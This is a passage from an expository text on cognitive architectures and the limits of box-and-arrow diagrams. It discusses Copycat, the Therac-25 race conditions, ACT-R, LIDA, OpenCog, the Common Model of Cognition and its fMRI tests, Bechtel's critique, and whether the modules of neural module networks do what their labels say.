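Mitchell prints a full run of the program on another problem of this kind, in which abc becomes abd and the program has to change mrrjjj. Most people answer mrrkkk. A less obvious answer is mrrjjjj, which comes from reading the string as groups of one, two and three letters and increasing the last group to four. To find this answer, the program has to detect the lengths of the groups, which it does not do automatically. The table shows the answers it would have given if it had stopped at various points in the run.

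| Point in the run | Temperature | State of the Workspace | Answer if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 225 codelets | 58 | A poor rule, "replace by d", has displaced the better one | mrrddd |
| After 480 codelets | Fairly high | The better rule is back; c corresponds to a single j | mrrjjk |
| Later | 36 | m, rr and jjj are all groups; c corresponds to the group jjj | mrrkkk |
| Later still | Not given | The lengths 1, 2 and 3 form a sequence; c again corresponds to a single j | mrrjjk |
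| End | 11 | c corresponds to the group jjj, and letters to lengths | mrrjjjj |

After about 200 codelets had run, one happened to record that rr has length 2, which activated "length". The program did not use this, and the activation decayed. It had failed to fit the lone m into any larger structure, and the groups rr and jjj made it more likely to try groups elsewhere, so it eventually made m a group of one. This activated "length" again, and codelets soon connected the lengths 1 to 2 and 2 to 3. The successor links in abc had already made "successor" highly active, so the program was more likely to look for a rising sequence in the second string as well.

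Mitchell ran the program 1,000 times on this problem. It answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj 42 times. Lower temperatures indicate stronger structures, and the average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj. By this measure, the program built stronger structures when it gave the rarer answer.

From the three-box diagram, a reader can predict that the program will not form new concepts during these runs, because the Slipnet's structure is fixed. A reader who also knew which concepts are in the Slipnet could predict that holding "length" at zero activation would rule out mrrjjjj but leave mrrkkk possible. But the diagram doesn't show which answer a run will give or when "length" will become active. It also leaves out temperature, which affects decisions of every kind.

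Watching a few runs is a poor substitute. If mrrjjjj has a 4.2% chance of appearing in each run, an observer has a 42% chance of missing it in 20 runs and would need about 70 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that an observer can divide a finished run of their program into distinct processes, but that the division isn't intrinsic to the system. They compare the observer to a basketball commentator who explains a basket by following the ball, although players who never touched it helped create the opening. They are right that a codelet may serve several developments at once, so a process such as "finding the lengths" has no clear edges. But the run still has definite causes. On an ordinary serial computer, the program gets its randomness from a random number generator, so anyone with the code and the generator's starting value can replay a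 run exactly, then delete one codelet and see what changes.

### Can perception be a separate module?

Copycat was part of an argument about how to model thought. Many earlier programs started from a description that a person had written. The structure-mapping engine, or SME, is the best known of those that make analogies. Given one description of the solar system and another of an atom, it works roughly as follows:

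1. It pairs relations that appear in both descriptions, such as "attracts" and "revolves around".
2. It keeps sets of pairs that are consistent, so that if the sun corresponds to the nucleus in one pair, it does so in all of them.
3. It combines these sets into an overall mapping, and prefers mappings in which the relations form a connected system.
4. It carries over facts that the first description has and the second lacks, as candidate inferences.

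Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that a person had already done the hard part by choosing to include "attracts" in the description of the solar system and leave out the colour of the sun. They called the missing process of building a description that suits the situation "high-level perception", and argued that it cannot be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle. If they are right, no diagram of a mind should have one box for building representations and another for reasoning with them.

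Their argument starts from the fact that the same thing needs different descriptions in different contexts. For example, comparing DNA to a zipper requires describing its two strands, while comparing it to a computer program requires describing the information it carries. This is hard to dispute, and it counts against a module that gives everything one fixed description.

They also need the premise that nobody can choose the right description before the reasoning begins. This is plausible too, but it only rules out designs in which the description is finished first and information passes only from description to reasoning. A separate reasoning module could request more information when it cannot proceed. Hearsay-II worked much like this, with one program using a phrase to predict a word and another going back to the sound to check for it. The two programs influenced each other's work, but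 the team could still have replaced either of them.

Chalmers and his co-authors could answer that a module might avoid the problem by putting everything into its description, but that the reasoner would then face a hopeless search for the relevant facts. The difficulty of that search depends on the size of the domain. In Copycat's world of a few letters and 60 concepts, a program could list every plausible description of xyz. Copycat therefore cannot show that the search is too hard, though it may well be too hard for wars or lost luggage. Mitchell herself wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system on problems that need many more concepts.

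Copycat's runs are also weaker evidence for inseparability than they seem. In the mrrjjj run, the description of the second string depended on the first, but Mitchell attributes the link between the lengths 1 and 2 to the successor links in abc, which had made "successor" active. That influence didn't require a correspondence between the strings. A program might get the same benefit by describing abc first, leaving "successor" active while it described mrrjjj, and passing both descriptions to a separate mapper.

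Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception* (1998) that mapping is a separate process that works the same way on any subject. They accepted that analogy involves several processes, such as retrieving a similar case and aligning the two descriptions, but held that alignment is the defining one. In their view, these processes can alternate. Brian Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS, which explained physical events by analogy, had already alternated mapping with further analysis in the 1980s.

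The claim that mapping works on any subject has good support in the sense that SME contains no facts about planets or atoms and can run on any description in the right format. Copycat's codelets and concepts, by contrast, are for letters. But if a person has written both descriptions with the analogy in mind, SME's success shows only that it can find a match that someone has made easy to find. A fair test would use descriptions that other programs had written for other purposes.

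Mapping may also change the descriptions it compares. Gentner and Forbus (2025) write that when two relations correspond but are not identical, the process may replace both with a common abstraction. A diagram of their theory therefore needs an arrow back from mapping to representation. The other side has made a similar move. In his review, *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), Robert French gives a standard list of four processes (recognising a source, mapping, transfer and learning) and says that he and his co-authors had suggested adding representation-building and parallel interaction. Even with these additions, the list still consists of distinct processes.

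Both sides can therefore accept arrows in both directions, but they still disagree about whether the boxes are separate parts. Neither side can settle this by building a program that gives human-like answers. A more informative test would be to replace Copycat's correspondence-building codelets with SME, leave the rest of the program unchanged, and see whether it still reads xyz backwards when a problem requires it.

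### The Therac-25

Copycat's designers wanted the order of events to vary. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, variations in timing led to fatal overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which massive overdoses killed or seriously injured patients.

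The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons it used a weak beam, which magnets spread out. For X-rays it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and a device below the target evened out the X-ray beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam while the turntable was set for electrons, with nothing between the full beam and the patient.

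One computer ran several tasks in turn, starting them every tenth of a second, and the tasks communicated through variables in shared memory. The article's account of the program, *Therac-25 software development and design*, says that the tasks had no real synchronisation apart from these variables, and that testing a variable and setting it were not a single indivisible operation. Suppose one task checks whether the operator is editing the prescription and finds that she isn't. If she starts to edit before the task acts on this, the keyboard task changes the variable, but the first task continues with out-of-date information. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which task acts first.

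Something similar happened twice at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, saw the mistake, moved the cursor back up the screen, and changed it to "e" for electrons. Several tasks were then at work:

1. When the cursor had first reached the bottom of the screen, the keyboard task had marked the prescription as complete.
2. The treatment task had read the mode from a shared variable, chosen the beam settings for X-rays, and begun to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
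3. The operator made her correction within those eight seconds, and the keyboard task stored the new mode.
4. Another task read the new mode and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The treatment task was supposed to check for changes while it set the magnets. But a subroutine cleared the flag that controlled this check after the first magnet, so the task missed the correction and kept the settings for X-rays.

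The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator turned it on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual described only as a "dose input 2" error. Both patients died from their overdoses.

The turntable task worked correctly, and so did the keyboard task by its own rules. The mistake was in the treatment task, which cleared a flag too soon. A careful reader of the code could have found it, but nobody could have told from that task alone how much it mattered. The machine worked properly if the operator typed slowly or made no corrections. She and the hospital's physicist could reproduce the fault only once she typed fast enough.

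An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault. It blew fuses there but overdosed no one, because separate circuits kept the beam from turning on when the turntable was in the wrong position. The Therac-25's designers relied on software for much of this protection. The Therac-20's years of safe use reflected its software and circuits together, so they were little evidence that the software would be safe without the circuits.

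The manufacturer's safety analysis had the same weakness. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure. It seems to have covered only hardware failures. In Tyler, no hardware had failed, and each task had selected a mode that the operator had typed.

After the second accident in Tyler, the manufacturer told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the key's contacts. This prevented operators from entering late corrections but did not change the tasks or their shared variables. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different fault.

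While the operator set up a treatment there, the program repeatedly checked whether the turntable was in position, unless a shared variable was zero, which meant that no check was needed. One of the tasks added 1 to the variable on every pass to keep it above zero. But the variable was a single byte, which can only count to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. A tester who pressed it at 100 random moments would have had a 68% chance of never seeing the fault.

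Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the accidents, so only partial information is available about how the company developed and managed the software. Leveson and Turner warn against treating the accidents as the result of particular bugs, because most accidents come from complex interactions between components and activities. But repairing the fault in Yakima did not require redesigning the boxes or arrows. The manufacturer changed the program to set the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1 each time.

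## What the diagrams of ACT-R, LIDA and OpenCog leave out

The Therac-25's tasks shared memory, so one task could change a value that another relied on. ACT-R's design rules out most interference of this kind. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon have developed since the early 1990s. Researchers use it to write programs that do a task roughly as a person would, then compare the programs' response times and errors with people's.

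### ACT-R's buffers

The usual diagram of ACT-R has a box of production rules in the middle, each pairing a condition with an action. Around it are modules for vision, hand movements, factual memory, the current goal and partial results. Each module has a buffer that holds one small item, such as "3 + 4 = 7". The rules can read the buffers and send requests to the modules, but they cannot access the modules' contents directly. Factual memory may contain hundreds of sums, but the rules can use only the one in its buffer.

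The modules run at the same time, but only one rule can fire at a time. One cycle works like this:

1. The program compares every rule's condition with the contents of the buffers.
2. If several rules match, it chooses the one with the highest utility, a learned estimate of how well the rule has worked, with some random noise added.
3. After 50 ms, the chosen rule takes effect. It can change the buffers and send requests to modules.
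4. Each module works on its request at its own speed and puts the result in its buffer, where it may allow another rule to match.

Suppose a model has to add 3 and 4 and press the key for the answer. ACT-R calculates the time to retrieve a fact as

time = F × e^(−A)

where A is the fact's activation and F is a constant that the modeller sets. With F at 1 second and A at 1.2, retrieval takes 301 ms.

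| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The digits are in the buffer for partial results, and a rule for addition matches |
| 50 ms | The rule fires and requests a fact about 3 and 4 |
| 351 ms | Memory puts "3 + 4 = 7" in its buffer, and a second rule matches |
| 401 ms | The second rule fires and sends a request to press 7 |

While memory is searching, up to six other rules can fire, and one of them might direct the eyes to the next problem. If a new digit and the retrieved fact reach their buffers together and need different rules, one has to wait 50 ms. This is because only one rule can fire at a time, although everything else in the program runs in parallel.

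This is the strongest case so far for taking a diagram literally. The arrows are accurate because the software enforces them, much as chip designers keep signals to the wires. A modeller can bypass the restriction by using a command that runs arbitrary code inside a rule, but the model then no longer follows the theory.

Even so, the diagram omits a route. A fact's activation has two parts:

A = B + ΣWS

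B is higher for facts that the model has used often or recently. The sum adds support from items in certain buffers, where W is the attention each item gets and S is the strength of its association with the fact. If the two digits contribute 1.0 of the 1.2 in the example, switching off this support lowers A to 0.2 and lengthens the retrieval from 301 to 819 ms, even though the same rule sends the same request. The usual diagram has no arrow from the buffer for partial results to factual memory. When a rule clears a buffer, the buffer's contents also go into factual memory without any request to store them. Anderson and his colleagues describe both mechanisms openly, but the diagram doesn't show them.

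Practice can change which boxes a task needs without changing the diagram. If the modeller turns on a form of learning called production compilation, ACT-R can merge two rules that fire in succession and build the fact retrieved between them into the new rule. After enough practice, a single rule responds to 3 and 4 with a press of 7 after 50 ms. Deleting "3 + 4 = 7" from factual memory would ruin the model's performance before practice but have no effect afterwards.

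Writing software to match a diagram can make the diagram an accurate description of the program, but not of a person. When a person presses a key in response to a light, they may use connections between vision and movement that bypass anything like a production rule. A model without those connections can still match the person's response times.

### LIDA's overlapping cycles

Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis built LIDA on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many unconscious processes compete, and the winner's content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the others. LIDA's diagram shows a loop called the cognitive cycle:

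1. The program detects features of the scene, recognises objects and events, and puts them in a workspace.
2. The contents of the workspace prompt longer-term memories to add related facts and past events. Codelets like Copycat's build links between the pieces.
3. Other codelets look for particular kinds of content, such as danger, and gather pieces into coalitions. The coalition with the highest activation wins, and the program broadcasts its content to every module.
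4. The broadcast activates possible actions, the program selects one, and the memories learn from what was in the broadcast.

In 2011, Tamas Madl, Baars and Franklin estimated how long these steps take in people. They put recognition at 80 to 100 ms after a stimulus appears, the broadcast at 200 to 280 ms, and the selection of an action 60 to 110 ms later. A full cycle would take 260 to 390 ms.

The modules never stop working, and cycles overlap, though someone who reads the loop as an ordered list will expect step 4 to finish before step 1 starts again. If each cycle takes 300 ms and a new one begins every 100 ms, three are always in progress. Suppose a ball appears and bounces 100 ms later. The program is still linking the ball to stored memories when it recognises the bounce, and the ball and the bounce end up in the same workspace. A codelet can then gather them into one coalition, and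 the resulting broadcast can't be assigned to either cycle alone.

In LIDA, only the broadcasts have to happen one at a time, and no clock sets when they occur. For example, the program starts one when a coalition's activation passes a threshold or when too long has passed since the last broadcast. This makes LIDA asynchronous in much the same way as Hearsay-II, the speech program with a shared blackboard. A busy scene can change both how often broadcasts happen and what they contain.

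The 2011 estimates are compatible with this, but they are weak evidence for cycles in people. Madl and colleagues took them from experiments on separate phases, such as how soon brain activity differs between two kinds of picture. A cascade could produce similar delays between the first signs of recognition and the choice of an action.

### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

OpenCog is an open-source project that Ben Goertzel helped found to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can learn to do as wide a range of things as a person can. Its AGI design, CogPrime, later renamed PrimeAGI, runs on OpenCog's software. It stores every kind of knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links in which one link can join more than two nodes. Several programs work on this network. One reasons with uncertain facts, another evolves small programs by mutation and selection, and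 others look for patterns, form new concepts or decide which parts of the network deserve attention.

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) say in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* that the essence of the design is how closely its programs work together. They claim that the result would be more intelligent than the same parts in "separate 'black boxes'". Goertzel calls this cooperation cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, another should be able to use its unfinished work and help it continue.

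One of their examples is a robot in a preschool that has to judge whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. The reasoning program lists the inferences that might give an answer and estimates each one's chance of success from similar inferences in the past. If none looks promising, it can pass the problem on. The robot has a list of children who became regular visitors and a list of those who did not, so the evolutionary program can search for a rule that separates them. Perhaps it finds that older males in ties seldom come back. Bob is wearing a tuxedo, which the rule doesn't cover, but the reasoning program can infer that a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress and conclude that Bob probably won't return either. (This is a thought experiment. The authors do not report a robot that did it.)

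A box-and-arrow diagram of OpenCog can show that the reasoning program and the evolutionary program both have access to the Atomspace, but it shows very little about which program influences which. Five programs connected to a shared store need only five lines on a diagram, yet there are 20 ways for one of them to influence another. A program can also influence another without requesting its help. Every item in the store has a number for its short-term importance, which the programs use to select what to work on, and a program that uses an item raises its number. The reasoning program can therefore change what the evolutionary program works on just by using an item.

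Working memory in this system consists of whichever items in the Atomspace currently have the highest short-term importance. It isn't a separate part either, because it is the same store as long-term memory, so an engineer couldn't remove it and leave long-term memory intact.

### OpenCog's own diagrams

*The Architecture of Human-Like General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Iklé and Wigmore, 2012) proposes a single diagram for any human-like mind. It merges, with light modifications, earlier diagrams that include LIDA's cognitive cycle, Aaron Sloman's high-level model of cognition, and James Albus's design for intelligent robots. *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Monroe) describes the boxes as the standard kinds of memory and process that psychology textbooks review. Agreement among designers and textbooks may be a reason to take the boxes seriously, but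 it is not evidence from a running system.

The 2013 book includes a list that matches CogPrime's components to this diagram of the mind's overall architecture. The Atomspace, the store through which nearly everything in the program passes, has "no clear correlate" in the diagram. The pattern miner, a program that finds regularities in data, corresponds to some of the arrows. Someone who assumed that every part of the program had a box would miss both. The diagram also doesn't show that a process drawn as an arrow can fail or take a long time, like any other process.

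OpenCog also has a large diagram of its structures and processes. The online version of Goertzel's (2012) overview, *CogPrime*, says the diagram is "not a real flowchart of everything happening in OpenCog" because such a flowchart would be far too large for one image. Even a complete flowchart would not show which process will act next, because that depends on which process is stuck, which in turn depends on the problem and on everything the system has learned so far.

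### What Goertzel's formula measures

Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make the idea precise. For each outcome that a process might bring about, his formula multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1: how much the outcome would advance the system's goals, how much evidence supports that judgement, how likely the process is to bring the outcome about with the resources it has, and how much evidence supports that estimate. The process's confidence is the highest product it can find, and

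stuckness = 1 − confidence

The reasoning program's confidence is the product of its best option's four scores, and its stuckness is one minus its confidence. If the best option for Bob scores 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, confidence is 0.072 and stuckness is 0.93. Multiplying the scores can make a process look stuck even when its prospects are good, since an option that scores 0.8 on all four still gives a stuckness of 0.59.

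Goertzel's index of synergy between two processes is roughly how often exactly one of them is stuck. To avoid picking a single threshold, he divides the scale of stuckness into intervals and takes a weighted average over them. But the index measures whether two processes fail at different times, not whether they help each other. Two programs on unconnected computers, each stuck half the time independently of the other, would get a high score because exactly one would be stuck in half of all situations.

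A second part of his theory comes closer to measuring help. Suppose process A has to get from the conclusion that Bob is nice to the conclusion that he is helpful. It can do this directly or by way of process B. Goertzel conjectures that if the two processes have strong synergy, the indirect route will often be much cheaper:

cost of translating A's work for B + cost of B's step + cost of translating back ≪ cost of A's own step

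If each translation takes 10 units and B's step takes 30, using B takes 50 in total, which is worthwhile when A would need 500 on its own. Goertzel also suggests that the two processes should represent problems in similar but not identical ways. B cannot use A's unfinished work if their representations have too little in common, and it will probably get stuck wherever A does if the representations are almost the same.

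A diagram could show these costs as numbers on the arrows, but the numbers would vary from problem to problem. The formal model assumes that each process chooses its next step by looking for patterns in the system's own history, but Goertzel wrote that OpenCog's processes did not yet do this systematically.

### How much synergy anyone has shown

Goertzel calls his arguments about synergy in PrimeAGI "hand-wavy" and presents his main mathematical claims as conjectures. He says the synergy between two of the concept-forming methods is clear in principle but that nobody has studied it systematically in practice.

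Goertzel and Monroe cite earlier papers on particular pairs of processes. In one, from 2014, Cosmo Harrigan and colleagues ran the reasoning program together with the one that allocates attention. On two standard test problems, the reasoning program did adequately and the attention program added little. Harrigan and his co-authors suggested that attention would help more on versions with distracting information, which is plausible because the standard problems contain little that a reasoner needs to ignore. But the study did not produce a positive result for this pair, which is a central example of synergy.

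Goertzel has also argued that synergy is "tricky" because ten processes might work together very well even if no five of them do. Tests of a partly built system could then disappoint even if the full design would succeed. This is possible, since many machines do nothing useful with half their parts missing. But it means that results from a partly built system can hardly count against the theory, and OpenCog has only ever implemented part of the design.

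Researchers could directly measure what communication between two processes adds without using the whole design. They could run both with full communication, then run them again with the same total computing time but no access to each other's unfinished work, take the better answer from the second run, and compare the results. Comparing the pair with either process alone would not be enough, because two independent methods often solve more problems than one.

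*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) acknowledges that nobody has yet built a human-level AGI or developed a theory that could guide its design as precisely as aerodynamics guides engineers. Cognitive synergy is still a reason to distrust a diagram of separate boxes, but without such a theory it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular change to OpenCog would do.

### The Common Model of Cognition

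In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a diagram of what they thought the leading architectures had come to share. They drew mainly on ACT-R, Soar (which Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom began in the 1980s) and Rosenbloom's newer Sigma. Their Common Model of Cognition has five main parts: perception, action, working memory, a declarative memory for facts, and a procedural memory that evaluates possible actions and controls the flow of information. Like ACT-R, it has a cycle of about 50 ms.

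The parts can contain very different machinery. Ororbia and Kelly, in *A Neuro-Mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition*, describe CogNGen, an architecture that uses neural networks for all five. Its procedural memory is a network that learns by predicting its input, where ACT-R has a set of if-then rules. The box for working memory varies just as much:

| Architecture | What serves as working memory |
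|---|---|
| ACT-R | The buffers, each of which holds one item |
| LIDA | A workspace in which codelets build structures |
| OpenCog | The items with the highest importance in the shared store |
| CogNGen | A separate set of slots, built on the same memory model as its long-term memory |

The Common Model would therefore predict the effects of damage poorly unless someone specified how its modules are implemented. Overwriting random items in CogNGen's long-term memory need not affect the current contents of its working memory slots. In OpenCog, the same kind of damage could destroy items in both long-term and working memory. But the Common Model's diagram might still describe how information moves between large parts of the brain, and researchers have tested this.

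### Seven diagrams and 200 brains

Andrea Stocco and colleagues published the main test in 2021. They used Human Connectome Project scans of 200 people doing tasks in seven domains, including language, mathematics, gambling and working memory. The scans were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The researchers matched each of the model's five parts to a brain region. In Ororbia and Kelly's summary of this work, procedural memory corresponds to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and working memory to a network in the frontal and parietal lobes.

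Stocco and colleagues then used dynamic causal modelling, which represents a diagram as an equation:

dx/dt = Ax + Cu

Here x lists the activity in each region, and u describes what the task presents. C sets which regions the task affects directly, and A contains the strength of every connection. If the diagram has no arrow from one region to another, the corresponding number in A is fixed at zero. A second set of equations predicts the blood oxygen signal this activity would produce. The method then estimates how probable the recorded data are under each diagram, averaged over the possible connection strengths. A diagram with extra arrows can fit more patterns, but the averaging lowers its estimate if the arrows aren't needed.

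The Common Model outperformed six alternatives by a wide margin, both in each domain and across all domains combined. The alternatives were based on earlier proposals in neuroscience. Three were hierarchies, in which signals pass through levels, and three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which one region communicates with all the others.

Comparing the model with rivals gives better evidence than finding that brain activity is consistent with it, because most of the rivals would probably be consistent with the activity to some extent too. But the comparison covered only seven diagrams. Five regions have 20 possible one-way connections between them, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible diagrams, so an untested one could still fit much better than the best of the seven.

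The comparison also tests the arrows much more than the boxes. The method can compare diagrams only if they explain the same data, so every diagram had to use the same regions, and the comparison could not include a design with four or nine parts. The test could not confirm the 50 ms cycle either, because the scanner took an image about every 0.72 seconds, long enough for 14 cycles, and the blood oxygen signal lags several seconds behind the neural activity.

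In 2022, Holly Hake, Catherine Sibert and Stocco reanalyzed the same data without relying on a small sample of diagrams. They looked for connections using Granger causality, the prediction test from the research on speech. The network they found shared many connections with the Common Model but also had others, which the researchers thought were related to memory for events and to control. The model therefore seems roughly right about the large routes but incomplete. However, besides the risk of a hidden common cause, Granger causality has another weakness in fMRI. If blood flow responds more slowly in one region than in another, the slower region can seem to follow the faster one even when its neurons fired first.

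Sibert, Hake and Stocco also tested the Common Model that year on people resting in the scanner, and it again did better than six alternatives. This makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on something peculiar to the tasks, but the model was still compared with only a few other diagrams.

### Bechtel's case for several architectures

In *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, William Bechtel (2023) argues that looking for one architecture is a mistake because the brain contains several, each with its own way of processing information. He criticises Soar, the ACT family and neural networks modelled on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He doesn't discuss the Common Model, but much of his argument applies to it.

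Cats that have lost their neocortex can still live in a protected laboratory and choose between actions. In one experiment, researchers cut the connection between the brain stem and spinal cord of kittens and put them on a treadmill. The kittens' legs still moved in a coordinated way and changed from walking to running as the belt sped up. Circuits in the spinal cord can produce such rhythms without retrieving facts or matching rules. They use pairs of neurons that inhibit each other. While one neuron is active, it makes one muscle contract and keeps the other neuron quiet. As its activity fades, the second neuron takes over.

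Many neurons in the hypothalamus, which monitors hunger and other bodily needs, release chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. A diagram can show this as an arrow only if its author knows where the receptors are.

Some chemicals change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. The neurons that control a lobster's stomach form different circuits depending on which chemicals are present. In the leech, serotonin promotes swimming and dopamine promotes crawling. One set of arrows can therefore stand for several circuits, and predicting the behaviour requires knowing the chemical state as well as every connection.

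Bechtel concludes that these brain systems form a heterarchy, a network in which no single part is in charge. The hypothalamus registers needs, chemicals such as dopamine set priorities, and the neocortex, among its other functions, supplies detailed information about the surroundings. He expects evolution to produce this kind of arrangement because it modifies existing parts rather than designing a chain of command from scratch.

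Defenders of the Common Model could reply that it was never meant to cover digestion or walking. Bechtel anticipates a version of this objection and answers that it separates reasoning from processes that reasoning depends on. His remark that people think about food at academic conferences doesn't help much, since a need can supply a goal without changing how people reason about it. His point about dopamine is stronger because dopamine acts within the neocortex. But even if he is right, a diagram of the neocortex and its main partners could make good predictions if the brain's chemical state stayed fairly constant.

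The most serious conflict is over the basal ganglia. Their output neurons are normally active and inhibit many other regions, and an action can go ahead only when that inhibition stops. In Bechtel's account, the basal ganglia settle the competition between possible actions by comparing how strongly other regions are active, and they have too little input capacity to receive the information those regions are processing. ACT-R and the Common Model give them the much more demanding job of matching rules such as "if the digits are 3 and 4, request their sum", which requires detecting which digits are present.

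The analysis of Stocco's data reduced each region to a single signal that rises and falls. It can therefore show that the frontal lobe influences the basal ganglia, but not whether the influence carries the identity of a digit or only the strength of the activity. The input neurons of the basal ganglia are arranged according to the regions that supply them, so they receive some information about where a signal came from. To find out whether they receive enough to match rules, researchers could record from them while an animal remembers different items that produce equally strong activity in the neocortex. If the recordings do not differ between items, the basal ganglia do not match rules about those items, though they may still select actions.

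## Whether a box does what its label says

Bechtel's doubt about the basal ganglia concerns a label, because these structures exist but may not match rules. AI programmers face this problem all the time, because they can give a piece of code any name without changing what it does.

### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers were calling parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they led people, above all the researchers themselves, to believe things that nobody had shown. Melanie Mitchell, one of Copycat's designers, later listed the lure of such names among common fallacies about AI, according to the online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

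McDermott's remedy was to rename the parts, for example by calling a program's main loop G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, and then try to convince someone that G0034 does part of the work of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, in which a program represents "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a HAPPINESS node to a STATE-OF-MIND node. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

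The renamed program runs exactly as before, so any confidence that disappears must have come from the name. The name may still be accurate. A routine that sorts lists still sorts them when it is called G0034, and anyone can check this by giving it some lists. It is harder to check whether a routine deserves the name UNDERSTAND, because people disagree about what it would have to do.

A name that was once accurate can also become misleading. In 2013 a commenter on the forum post *Transparency in safety-critical systems* argued that reading source code makes safety reviewers worse at their job. Suppose a programmer writes a function that correctly computes X, and other people later extend it to compute Y and Z, where it fails 0.01% of the time. Reviewers who see a name that refers to X will mostly write tests for X. The commenter wanted two teams to write the program separately and test each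 other's version without seeing the source. Each team would then test a scrambled copy of its own program, believing the other team had written it.

Another commenter replied that testing from outside covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The figure of 0.01% supports this reply, since a thousand random tests of Y and Z would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Automatic tools that analyse source code could do better, and names have no effect on them. Nobody in the discussion cited an experiment on reviewers, so how much names mislead them is unclear. The first commenter also accepted that code without its names and comments loses about half its transparency, which suggests that the names are often informative. (Designers who call a language-model agent a "planner" or a "critic" take the same risk.)

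### Modules called "find" and "count"

In a hand-written program, a box's label at least records what the programmer meant the code to do, but in a trained network it may record only what the designer hoped training would produce.

Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s, answer questions by assembling small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network is supposed to work like this:

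1. A parser turns the sentence into a short program: count the dogs, count the black dogs, and compare the two numbers.
2. "Find" takes the word "dogs" and gives each candidate region of the picture a probability of containing a dog.
3. "Filter" takes these probabilities and the word "black", and keeps high probabilities only for black dogs.
4. "Count" turns each set of probabilities into a number, and "equal" compares the numbers.

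Designers usually train the modules only on whether the final answer is right, so a module may not do what its label says, even if the intermediate outputs seem to show the reasoning. If the question is how many black dogs there are, the "find" module might select only the black dogs instead of all the dogs, and "filter" might pass on whatever it receives. The count would still be correct, so training would not correct either module. An engineer who then used "find" to count all the dogs would get too low a number.

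Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how often modules do what their labels say. Their networks had to decide whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so parsing mistakes could not affect the results. For 536 examples, annotators drew boxes around whatever each module should have selected, and the researchers compared these boxes with the regions the module gave a probability above 0.5.

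They scored each module with F₁, which combines precision P, the share of selected regions that were right, with recall R, the share of the right objects that the module selected:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, but a perfect "find" could have reached only 0.89 because the candidate regions did not always fit the objects. The table shows four versions of the network. A similar network without modules got 71.7% of the sentences right.

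| Version | Correct answers | F₁ for "find" | F₁ for "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Restricted "count" | 69.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Restricted "count", with supervision of "find" and "filter" | 69.6% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The same, with words represented in isolation | 68.7% | 0.52 | 0.41 |

In the top row, "find" almost never did its named job, yet the network was nearly as accurate as the one without modules. The flexible "count" could use the visual features of each region, so it could do the work of "find" and "filter" itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the probabilities from "find" were meaningless. The restricted "count" used only the probabilities and the overlap between regions, so it needed the earlier modules to select the right regions.

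To provide the supervision, the researchers first trained "find" and "filter" on other pictures, annotated to show which regions contained the object. The last row addresses a problem caused by language models representing each word in its context. The representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, in which case "find" can look for red cars and "filter" has nothing left to do. The researchers prevented this by blanking out the other words.

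Together the changes raised the score for "find" from 0.12 to 0.52 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Despite this large improvement, the label is still only roughly true, and it fits much better for some objects than for others. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. "Relocate", which the researchers did not supervise directly, scored slightly lower in the final version than in the first (0.21 against 0.27).

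A label can also become false because another box is missing. Subramanian and colleagues built a second network to answer questions about written passages, such as which touchdown in a football game was the longest. Its "find" module should select every touchdown, and another module should pick the longest. If the designer leaves out the module for picking maximums, "find" has to select the longest touchdown by itself. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing made the remaining ones less accurate at the jobs they were named for.

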